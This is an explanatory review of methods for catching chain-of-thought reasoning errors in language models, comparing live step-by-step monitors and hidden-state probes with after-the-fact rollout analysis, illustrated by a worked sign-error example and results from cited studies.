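# Catching Language Model Reasoning Errors as They Happen and Explaining Them Afterwards

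## Two moments at which a reasoning error can be examined

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This working can contain mistakes, such as a dropped sign or a misread quantity. A live monitor checks the chain of thought for such mistakes while the model is still writing, so that someone can stop or repair an answer that is about to go wrong. A post-hoc explanation is given after the answer and describes what caused it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring behaviour during use and investigating incidents afterwards as separate jobs in the oversight of AI generally.

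### How a model writes its reasoning

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token it takes the question and everything it has written so far and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. These internal numbers are the model's hidden states, also known as activations. When Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, recorded the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, each of its 42 layers supplied 3,584 numbers per token. From the final hidden state the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. For a problem x, the probability of writing the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is therefore a product:

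p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens and on no later ones.

Writing out reasoning steps began as a way of prompting models. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, traces it to researchers at Google Brain, who found in 2022 that asking models to reason step by step improved their results in arithmetic and common-sense tasks. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work at length in a chain of thought before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the writing helps. While a model computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back, so the chain of thought serves as working memory.

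A model's written reasoning may not include everything the model computed. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, and it varies from case to case.

### A sign error in five steps

Suppose a model is asked to subtract 3 × (4 − 10) from 50, halve the result, and then add 5. The correct answer is 39. The model produces the following trace, where a trace is the whole chain of thought from one attempt at one problem.

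| Step | The model's working | Correct working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| 2 | 3 × (−6) = −18 | 3 × (−6) = −18 |
| 3 | 50 − (−18) = 32 | 50 − (−18) = 68 |
| 4 | 32 ÷ 2 = 16 | 68 ÷ 2 = 34 |
| 5 | 16 + 5 = 21 | 34 + 5 = 39 |

Subtracting minus 18 means adding 18, but at step 3 the model subtracted 18 instead. Steps 4 and 5 are correct arithmetic on the wrong number from step 3. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called step accuracy, which counts a step as correct if it follows properly from the state before it, whether or not that state was right. By this measure the model got four out of five steps right, even though its final answer was wrong.

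The slip carries forward because "32", once written, is part of the input to every later token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that the model cannot undo an early error and can only write a correction later. If each step has the same chance p of being right, and no error is ever corrected, the chance that all t steps are right is p to the power t. At 99% per step, that gives 95% over five steps and 37% over a hundred.

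Real models depart from this formula in both directions. One error can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary, and altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of it was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, although models that think in writing before answering did not show the effect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a factual claim from an open model was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in a very small model and 1.71 in a larger one. A model may make these later errors even when it has the knowledge to avoid them. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the problem, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4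 defended wrong answers with further false claims, yet could separately identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively.

Many reasoning errors don't lead to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, made one step false, cut off the rest and had the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. In the remaining cases it bypassed or corrected the false step. Later errors can do more damage because they leave the model few steps in which to correct them. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number planted at the second step of a school mathematics solution cut accuracy by about 15%, and one planted at the last of four steps cut it by about 52%. All of these errors were planted, however, and a model's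 own error may be harder to correct because whatever caused it could still be affecting the next line.

### Evidence, question and time

A live monitor has only the prefix, which is the problem and the part of the trace written so far. Someone investigating afterwards has the whole trace and the outcome, and can also rerun the model from any point. A rollout is a fresh continuation sampled from a given prefix. The share of rollouts that end correctly estimates the prefix's continuation value, the probability of reaching a correct answer from there. A live system could also sample rollouts if users would wait for them, but it normally has no answer key to score them against.

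Better engineering cannot fully remove this handicap. Some quantities of interest, such as the best chance of success that a trace will still have at any later step, depend on text the model has yet to write. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) proved that no function of the prefix can return the exact value of such a quantity when the unwritten text could still change it. A monitor can at best estimate an average. It is unknown how much this matters in practice, because the team did not measure the variation.

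A live monitor predicts whether a trace will fail, either as a score or as a yes or no, and researchers grade these predictions over many traces. The usual grade is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong case a higher score than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Explaining why a trace failed requires a claim about that particular trace, for instance that the answer would have been 39 if step 3 had been right. To test such a claim, an investigator changes the supposed cause and checks whether the result changes too.

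Monitoring a model as it generates an answer also takes time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports about 26 milliseconds for one pass through a model with 7 billion parameters, and no measurable delay from copying out one layer's hidden states when the model serves a single request. That measurement excludes the time needed to judge the copied states. A monitor that reads the text takes longer. In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), the monitor is a second language model that receives each step as it appears and can send a signal to halt generation. Speed affects how much power an operator can give a monitor. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for checking hidden states in deployed models, separates inline checks, which can abort an answer, from asynchronous ones, which run alongside and only observe. An inline check can have a time limit and a rule for whether to let the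 answer through or block it if the check fails.

An investigation after the fact can take far longer. Subhnil and colleagues sampled at least 8 rollouts from each of the following points in a trace: the start, the first two steps, and every second step after that. A trace of twenty steps therefore needs at least 96 rollouts. Tracing the computation inside the model was slower still in March 2025, when Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that it took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words.

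### The sign error at three points

**After step 2**, the prefix contains two true statements, so a monitor that checks the text will correctly find no error. But the next step subtracts a negative number, which this model may often get wrong. An alarm at this point would be a prediction, since no error has occurred yet.

**After step 3**, the model has written the false line. A monitor that can do the arithmetic can flag and locate the error. One that only scores the likelihood of failure may show a higher score without identifying the sign error. Neither can determine whether the final answer will be wrong, because the model may write "wait, minus a minus is a plus" on the next line and reach 39. If an operator halts the model here, nobody will find out whether it would have recovered.

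**After the wrong answer.** An investigator can compare the model's answer, 21, with the correct answer, 39, and trace the mistake back to step 3. Re-running the model from before and after that step gives an estimate of how much it lowered the chance of a correct answer. Suppose 18 of 20 rollouts from the end of step 2 reach 39, but only 4 of 20 from the end of step 3 do. Whether this makes step 3 *the* error depends on the definition, since a few continuations recovered. It also remains unclear why the model wrote 32. It may have lost the minus sign while copying −18 from the line above, or kept the sign and misapplied the rule for subtracting negatives. Both mistakes produce the same text, so the investigator would need further experiments to distinguish them, with other numbers or on the hidden states.

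### Predicting a failure and finding its cause

A detector can correctly flag an error without indicating its cause, partly because of how developers build detectors. A common kind is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property, such as likely correctness, from a model's hidden states. Its training examples are usually labeled only right or wrong. Subhnil and colleagues point out that "wrong" covers problems beyond the model's ability, problems it would solve on another attempt, and attempts that one bad step ruined. Their probe for wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.81. They also tested several probes for locating the step after which a trace had no real chance of success, but none was more accurate on its own than a rule based only on the trace's length.

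Probes also pick up correlations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect, and that later layers may never use the information the probe finds. A probe might flag the five-step trace because problems with many negative numbers tend to end in wrong answers. The flag would be correct, but it would be the same if the error had come at step 1.

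To show that an internal feature affects a model's answer, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's researchers asked their model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then replaced its internal features for Texas with features for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that Claude was using the state as an intermediate step. Signals found by probes often do less well in this kind of test. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the model's output far less often than removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output. Jia and Mu could predict from hidden states whether Gemma would follow a planted error, but pushing the hidden states along the directions their probes had found, even at the strongest setting,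 changed only about a quarter of the cases in which Gemma had followed the error.

Knowing the cause of an error does not make it easy to detect the next one either. Suppose the investigation shows that the model mishandled the subtraction of a negative number. An alarm on every such subtraction would catch the next error of this kind, but if the model gets 98 in 100 of these subtractions right, 98 in 100 alarms will be false. The investigation also relied on a known outcome and a set of re-runs, which will not be available while the next trace is in progress.

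*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared the two abilities using AI agents that had failed at office tasks for a simulated online shop. In one condition, a model received a complete run, was told that it had failed, and chose one action to replace. In the other, a model followed the run as it unfolded, without knowing how it would end, and could replace one action just before the agent took an irreversible step. The score was the gain in the agent's success rate over replaying its original action. On the same 62 failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points after the fact and 30.6 live. Its live interventions tended to come early and to make the agent look something up, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no detectable gap. The score rewards any replacement that works, and Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair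 need not be at the earliest cause, just as writing 39 at step 5 would also correct the result of the sign error.

### One tool, two uses

Monitoring and explaining differ in timing and purpose, but the same tool can do both. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines the timing of an explanation by whether it comes before, during or after the event it explains, whatever method produced it. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a way to diagnose what a model's internal states contain, and researchers later adapted them into active monitors. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes probes for answers swayed by a planted hint, applied both before the model writes its chain of thought and after it finishes. A second language model can also read a trace line by line as it is written, ready to stop the model, or read the whole trace later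 alongside the right answer.

In work on faithfulness, "post-hoc reasoning" means that the model writes a chain of thought on which its answer does not depend. Tekofsky describes the usual test, which is to insert a mistake into the chain, or cut it short, and see whether the answer changes. A post-hoc explanation is instead an account that someone produces after the answer, and that person may well conclude that the model's reasoning was post-hoc.

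## Deciding which step is the error

Step 3 of the sign-error trace contains the first false statement, but 4 of 20 rollouts from there still reached the right answer. Suppose that only 1 in 20 does from the end of step 4. Step 4 is then the point of no return, after which the model rarely recovers, although the arithmetic there, 32 ÷ 2 = 16, is correct. An investigator looking for the false statement would pick step 3, and one looking for the point of no return would pick step 4. Only the first investigator could have identified the step while the model was still writing.

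### The first false step

The first false step is the earliest step in a trace that states something untrue. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for identifying this step to label 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. A false claim counts as an error whether it concerns the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's earlier steps. A plausible claim with an incomplete justification does not count. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error either, but a wrong calculation made while trying it is.

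These rules do not consider which mistake caused the final answer. In an example that the team gave its annotators, a trace gives a body's starting height as 2R at step 2, when the problem gives R, and uses 2R from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake, which determines the numerical answer. The error is still marked at step 2, the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because deciding which mistake determined the answer would require a second and less reliable judgement.

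As a result, the first false step may have little to do with the outcome. In 24 of the 237 traces, the final answer was right even though the reasoning contained a false step. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or made it in a branch that it later abandoned. In seven, the error was in a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the requested result. Only in two was the argument for the answer itself flawed. In one, the model had to count how many values in a physical theory lie below 14, and it wrongly claimed that the values come in identical pairs. The two values in the supposed pair were actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

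Whether a statement is true does not depend on what the model writes next, so a perfect checker could catch the first false step as soon as it appeared, but real checkers often detect it later. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. Suppose a model assumes early on that a triangle has two equal sides, and nothing it writes contradicts this until it calculates the sides as 3, 4 and 5. A monitor that marks the first step it rejects as the error will mark that calculation instead of the earlier assumption.

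Wang and colleagues describe the problem with two yes-or-no checks on each block of reasoning. The incoming check tests whether the block follows from the problem statement and the blocks already accepted, and the outgoing check tests whether it properly supports the next block. They prove that two traces can have identical results on every incoming check and still first show an inconsistency at different places, so no rule that uses only incoming checks can always find the right place. This follows almost directly from their definition of that place, which depends partly on the outgoing check. It also limits a live monitor less than it might seem, since the outgoing check needs only one further block. But the outgoing check shows only where the inconsistency appears. To find where the error began, their method goes back over the full trace and compares candidate steps.

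A reasoning step can be faulty without stating anything false. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, classified steps written by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by how they related to what earlier steps had established. The tasks were logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems. Traces in which the model committed to an answer that its own results or the task contradicted had about ten times the odds of ending wrong, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. Dropping a line of reasoning that could still have succeeded barely changed the odds (a factor of 1.07), but in the median case the model spent 21% of the trace's tokens elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all. Readers can rarely tell from a trace's text whether an abandoned line could have worked. Li and colleagues used a program to determine this from the rules of each puzzle, which isn't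 possible for most questions that people ask a model.

### How far annotators agree

Experts often pick different steps as the error, even with written rules. Before labelling their main set, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators independently marked the same 18 physics traces. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of annotators.

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
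|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 0.930 |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first error, within one step | 0.643 |
| Which step is the first error, exactly | 0.434 |

In the pilot, which covered only six questions, the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries something and moves on. The main study showed a similar pattern. Physicists labelled 174 of its traces, and two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, separately labelled all the traces through a structured debate. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with the 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

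Low agreement among annotators makes scores for locating errors harder to interpret. Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error, so a monitor can lose marks for choosing a step that another expert would have chosen. A label for the first error also doesn't show whether a later mistake decided the answer. The earlier dataset described in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) has this limitation because its annotators, at least three per trace, stopped at the first incorrect step.

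### The unrecoverable step

Subhnil and colleagues set aside the truth of individual statements and measured how likely the model was to reach the right answer from each point. They split a trace at blank lines and merged short blocks until every step had at least 400 tokens. Let s_t be the prefix that ends at step t, with s_0 being the problem alone, and let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The continuation value V_t and its estimate from K rollouts are then:

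V_t = P(Y = 1 | s_t) ≈ (correct rollouts from s_t) / K

A low value at one step does not prove that the trace is lost, because the model may notice its mistake two steps later. The team therefore used the best reachable value, which is the highest continuation value at the current step or any later step of the same trace, up to the last step T:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T)

V*_t can only stay level or fall as the trace goes on, since each new step removes one value from the list. The unrecoverable step is the first step at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. (The paper calls it the PIT step.)

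The threshold of 0.1 allows for one lucky success in 16 rollouts. One success in 16 is 0.0625, below the threshold, while two in 16 or one in 8 is 0.125, above it. So a trace counts as lost from a given point only if that point and every later tested point produced at most one success in 16 rollouts, or none in 8.

Suppose a six-step trace ends in a wrong answer, and an investigator samples 8 rollouts from the problem and 8 from the end of each step.

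| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate of V_t | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate of V*_t | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

V*_t first drops to 0.1 or below at step 5, so step 5 is the unrecoverable step. A quicker way to find it is to locate the last step whose own value is above 0.1, here step 4, and take the next one. The zero at step 2 does not matter, because three of the eight rollouts from step 3 succeeded. It was probably bad luck, since all eight rollouts will fail about 17% of the time if the true chance of success is 0.2. An older rule picks the first step with the lowest estimated value, here step 2. Subhnil and colleagues found that the two rules gave the same step in only 15.4% of the relevant traces from the 4-billion-parameter version of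 Qwen3, and in 12.5% from the 8-billion version.

The same calculation sorts wrong traces into three types. If every entry in the table had been zero, the trace would be a capability gap, meaning that the model had no real chance even from the bare problem. If two of the eight rollouts from step 6 had succeeded, it would be a near miss: the trace still had a chance at the last point tested and simply ended badly. The remaining type, to which the example belongs, is a trace lost at one step. The team's counts give these shares of all wrong traces:

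| Failure type | Best reachable value | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or less from the start | 56% | 53% |
| Lost at one step | falls to 0.1 or less partway | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | above 0.1 throughout | 5% | 9% |

About six in ten wrong traces, then, had no step partway through at which the model lost its chance of solving the problem. A capability gap may well contain an obvious false line, but correcting that one trace would probably not have been enough, since fresh attempts at the problem failed too. The problems were hard and mostly came from a set of mathematics questions. Easier problems would presumably produce fewer capability gaps.

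The type names also sound more certain than the measurements justify. Each rollout stopped at 4,096 tokens, so a continuation that needed more counted as a failure, while a rollout that reached the right answer through a bad argument counted as a success. In many traces labeled "lost at one step", the step marks the end of a decline rather than a sudden collapse. The best reachable value just before the unrecoverable step was usually already low, and only a minority of traces still had a value above 0.25.

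*HPFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, instead defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction can lead to the right answer once the model has rewritten everything after it. In the sign-error trace this is step 3, regardless of which later step ended the model's last chance of recovering. The replacement has to correct an error. If an investigator only rewords step 1 and lets the model continue, the model gets a second try at step 3 and may well succeed, even though nothing was wrong with step 1.

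### What the prefix leaves open

Subhnil and colleagues prove that a live monitor cannot always recover certain quantities, including V*_t. Among traces that end in a wrong answer, a monitor can work out V*_t from the prefix only if all the wrong-answer traces that share that prefix have the same V*_t.

In a made-up example, a model generates 300 continuations from one prefix. In 200 of them it next finds a promising approach, and its chance of success is then 1/2 until it gives its answer. In the other 100 it enters a dead end and has no chance. The value at the prefix is therefore 1/3. All 100 dead-end continuations fail, as do 100 of the promising ones. The promising failures are near misses, and the highest value they reach from the prefix onward is 1/2. The dead-end failures are lost at the step after the prefix, so their highest value is the 1/3 at the prefix itself. A monitor at the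 prefix has the same evidence about both groups, so the estimate of the highest value that minimizes squared error over the failures is the average, about 0.42, which is wrong for all 200 failed traces.

More training data or a better reading of the hidden states would not help with this, because the hidden states are computed from the prefix. The average may still be all an operator needs to decide whether to step in.

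The team did not measure how much V*_t varies in real traces, so we don't know how often they resemble this case. V*_t, the best reachable value, can stay constant even when the final answer is uncertain. For example, if the chance of success stays at 1/2 from some point until the model answers, V*_t stays at 1/2 throughout. The team therefore does not use the proof to explain why its probes had trouble locating the unrecoverable step. The proof also does not apply to completed traces, which one of the probes read.

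### Early mistakes and late losses

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about when reasoning fails. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions. They split each trace at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, with people checking its judgements. They defined a failure onset as a valid segment followed by an invalid one, and found that more than 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, the median unrecoverable step came 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

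Much of the gap probably arises because the teams were looking for different things. An onset is a mistake in the text, and a model can make a mistake long before it loses its chance of recovering. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this from the same 1.5B model. For each of 131 mathematics questions, they took one wrong trace, cut it at various lengths and sampled 32 rollouts from each cut. The model was right 50.3% of the time when it started from the problem alone. After the first 30% of a wrong trace, it was still right 38.3% of the time, about three quarters as often. The first 30% of a correct trace raised its accuracy to 70.3%.

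So the early part of a wrong trace lowers the model's chance of reaching the right answer, but on average most of that chance remains. The evidence is indirect, however. Kim and colleagues did not mark where the false steps were, and they chose questions that all the models in their comparison sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The average could also include a few traces from which the model could no longer recover.

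The two studies also count different traces. The median depth of 70% to 75% covers only traces lost at one step. It excludes capability gaps, the traces that had no chance of success from the start, which make up more than half of the wrong traces. If they counted as lost at 0%, the median over all wrong traces would be 0% for both models. Zhu and colleagues did not exclude capability gaps, and their sample may contain many. When they sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before an onset, they found a correct answer for somewhat more than 20% of the failed traces. For the rest, no sampled continuation succeeded, even though each started before the error. Either the model could not solve those problems or the team drew too few samples to find a success.

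Differences between models and problems could matter too. A larger model may be better at correcting its own mistakes, which would keep its traces recoverable for longer. *seqBench* (2025), a set of puzzles with adjustable difficulty, recorded the first rule violation in each solution and found that it tended to come earlier when a problem required a longer chain of steps or included more distracting facts.

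Labelling can widen the gap between the two results. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong traces ran much longer than correct ones, with most of the extra length after the onset. A mistake in segment 6 is 30% of the way through a trace of 20 segments but only 10% of the way through one of 60, so the longer a model continues after a mistake, the earlier the mistake's relative position. The judge's standard also matters. In 43.5% of wrong traces, the judge marked exactly one segment as invalid, so it accepted the later segments even though many built on the mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe an invalid segment in one place as one that does not follow from the problem and earlier segments, and in another as one whose error prevents a correct answer. Under the second description, the judge would have to predict what the model could still have done.

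The rollout method, by contrast, tends to place the error too late. Because V*_t is a maximum, one lucky batch of rollouts late in a trace makes the whole trace up to that point count as "recoverable". If the true chance of success has fallen to 3% and the next five tested prefixes get 8 independent rollouts each, there is about a 70% chance that at least one prefix produces a success and so scores above 0.1. Subhnil and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating some measurements with 16 rollouts, but more than 80% of the prefixes they tested had only 8.

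Neither team applied both measures to the same traces, so the size of each effect is unknown. Both results can be true, since a typical trace might contain its first mistake 20% of the way through and remain recoverable until 70%. In that case, an alarm between those points could still help, but many alarms would go off on traces that were about to recover on their own.

### Finding the step with rollouts

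An investigator who knows the right answer can find the decisive error without testing every step. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a binary search, applied to models that reason with tools such as a code interpreter. The search keeps the first half of a failed trace and samples several new endings. If any of them reaches the right answer, the trace was still recoverable at that point, and the search moves to the later half. Otherwise it moves to the earlier half. The search takes about four rounds to find the first irrecoverable step in a trace of 16 steps. That step does seem to matter. When one step was corrected and the model continued from there, correcting the first irrecoverable step rescued far more failed traces than correcting a random error.

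One unlucky batch can send a binary search into the wrong half of the trace. If each new ending from the midpoint has a 20% chance of success, all four in a batch will fail 41% of the time, and the search will then continue in the half where the trace was still recoverable. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling more endings at points where the model was uncertain after using a tool.

Subhnil and colleagues tested a similar search on 818 traces from the 4B model that had become unrecoverable at a single step. The search read the results for every second step, then narrowed the interval in which the best reachable value fell to 0.1 or below. It came within two steps of the unrecoverable step in 80.4% of cases, reading an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. At 8 rollouts per prefix, the search would need about 53 rollouts per trace, compared with 96 or more to scan a trace of twenty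 steps.

The 80.4% overstates the method's accuracy, because the search reused the stored rollout results that the team had already used to define the unrecoverable step. Any sampling error therefore affected the search and the reference answer in the same way. A search on a new failure would have its own sampling errors, and nobody has measured how often it would then find the same step. The margin of two steps in either direction is also generous for traces of this length. A rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the trace is within two steps of the reference answer for 44.6% of the same 818 traces.

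The reference answers are also uncertain because they rest on only 4 to 8 rollouts per prefix. A second collection, with twice as many rollouts, covered 815 of the 818 traces. In it, 84 traces changed category, with 76 becoming capability gaps and 8 becoming near misses, so about one trace in ten no longer had the step that the search was meant to find. Agreement with a more heavily sampled reference was 0.638 with 8 rollouts per prefix and 0.754 with 16.

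## Reading the written reasoning as it appears

A live monitor can read the chain of thought as the model writes it, although it cannot search for an error with scored rollouts. Reading the text requires no access to the model's hidden states, so an outside monitor can follow any model whose provider releases the chain of thought in real time. Some commercial services return only a summary of the reasoning, or only the answer, so their customers cannot monitor the model this way.

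### A monitor that checks each step

The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* is an ordinary language model with a long prompt and no special training. It works alongside the model that is solving the problem, in a loop of four operations:

1. Software collects the solving model's tokens until a blank line appears or the segment reaches 512 tokens. That segment counts as one step.
2. The software sends the monitor the problem, all the earlier steps and the new step.
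3. The monitor returns a verdict with five parts: whether the step contains an error, the type of error, a confidence between 0 and 1, the faulty words copied from the step, and a short explanation.
4. If the verdict is "error", the software halts the solving model. Otherwise the loop continues with the next step.

A correct verdict on step 3 of the sign-error trace would include a label of calculation error, the quote "50 − (−18) = 32" and an explanation that subtracting −18 means adding 18.

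Two rules in the prompt are meant to reduce false alarms. The monitor must ignore guesses and questions, such as "maybe x is even", and judge only statements that the model presents as conclusions. It must also judge only the newest step. If it misses the sign error at step 3, it is therefore not allowed to go back and flag it, and steps 4 and 5 contain no new errors to flag.

Sending the whole history each time also means that monitoring long traces takes a lot of computation. For a trace of n steps of equal length, the monitor processes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps' worth of text, which is 15 for five steps and 5,050 for a hundred. Storing the monitor's earlier computations can avoid most of the repetition.

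The prompt lists six types of error. The table illustrates them with a school problem that asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer is 72. The last column gives the share of errors for which the monitor picked the right step.

| Type of error | Example | Right step found |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Reads "half as many" as "twice as many" | 92% |
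| Logical fallacy | Argues that because sales halved in May, the total halves too | 77% |
| Calculation error | 48 + 24 = 62 | 95% |
| Reasoning loop | Rechecks 48 ÷ 2 = 24 without end | 97% |
| Goal deviation | Drifts into the history of the paper clip | 97% |
| Premature conclusion | Answers 96 with no working | 94% |

### What the monitor's 92% covers

Using Gemini 3 Flash, the monitor found the first faulty step in 92% of 600 traces. The best competing tool, a model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, found it in 74%. The list of error types made a large difference for some models. Without it, the monitor's score fell to 59% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 90% to 89% with the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

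Only a third of the test set consists of mistakes that models made unprompted. The team drew 100 traces from each of six sources, and in four of these, researchers had deliberately disrupted the reasoning, for instance by planting a wrong answer in the question. Such disruption tends to cause obvious errors. One method produced goal deviation in 92% of cases, and another mostly produced endless loops. Among the natural errors, logical fallacies and calculation errors were the most common, and the monitor located logical fallacies least well. Its accuracy on ordinary mistakes is therefore probably below 92%.

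The reference labels may also be cleaner than they would be for a harder task. Three doctoral students marked the first faulty step in each trace and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The physics annotators in the study by Yeadon and colleagues agreed far less often. The two teams measured agreement differently, but the simpler problems and planted errors in the monitor's test set probably explain much of the gap.

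The monitor raised false alarms on 2.1% of correct traces on one benchmark and 5.8% on another. How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 traces contained an error and the monitor still stopped 92% of those at the right step, it would stop 46 faulty traces there, along with between 20 and 55 of the 950 correct ones. At the higher false-alarm rate, more than half of these stops would be mistakes.

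Longer traces give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A false-alarm rate of 2.1% over a seven-step solution corresponds to about 0.3% per step. If steps were independent, a correct trace of a hundred steps, a length modern reasoning models often reach, would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

The monitor adds little waiting time because it can read one step while the solving model writes the next. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered school mathematics questions, responses took 0.86 times as long with the monitor as without it, probably because the monitor cut some of them short. The figure would then combine the time spent checking with the time saved by stopping. In a test with corrupted examples in the prompt, responses took 1.04 times as long. But stopping early does not supply a right answer. With the monitor running, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 76.2%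 to 78.0% on school mathematics and fell from 85.0% to 82.3% on a general knowledge test.

### Warning signs in the pattern of a trace

A step-by-step checker looks for a false line. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tests whether the overall pattern of a trace gives a warning even when no single line does. The method records only each sentence's function in the reasoning, not whether the sentence is true.

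The researchers used satisfiability problems, in which the model must decide whether a formula made of true-or-false variables, grouped into clauses, has some choice of values that makes every clause true. For example, "(A or B) and (not-A or B)" is satisfiable because setting B to true is enough, while "(A) and (not-A)" is unsatisfiable because A can't be both true and false. A standard program can check any answer, so the study needed no human judges. For each model, the researchers looked mainly at difficulty levels where it was right 30% to 90% of the time, which gave them both successes and failures to compare.

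Simple word-matching rules assigned each sentence a role: planning, assigning a value, checking a clause, backtracking, giving the final answer, or other. From the sequence of roles the researchers computed several features:

- the share of sentences in each role;
- how often the trace returned to a recent pattern of roles;
- how varied the next role was, given the current one;
- how far through the trace the model began to give its answer.

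Suppose a six-sentence trace runs plan, assign, check, check, check, answer. Half of its sentences are checks. The sentence after a check is another check two times out of three and the answer once. A trace that stays in one role like this scores low on variety.

Models differ in how they write, so a raw feature value means little on its own. The researchers standardised each feature x for each model m and difficulty level ℓ:

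z = (x − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation for that model and level, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers set the scale and the alarm threshold from each model's correct traces on half of the problems, then tested the alarm on the other half. They recomputed the features as each trace grew. Lead time is the number of sentences between the first alarm and the first sentence of the final answer.

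| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

These figures don't show how often the alarm went off on correct traces. An alarm that flagged 80% of all traces, right or wrong, would produce the same first row. One set of wrong Llama3-8B traces averaged 40 sentences, and the model began its answer about 77% of the way through, at roughly sentence 31. If those traces are typical, a lead time of 23 sentences puts the alarm near sentence 8. But Sourav and Balwani report that the score separated wrong traces from right ones better than chance only near the end of the trace, so many of the early alarms may have had little to do with the coming error.

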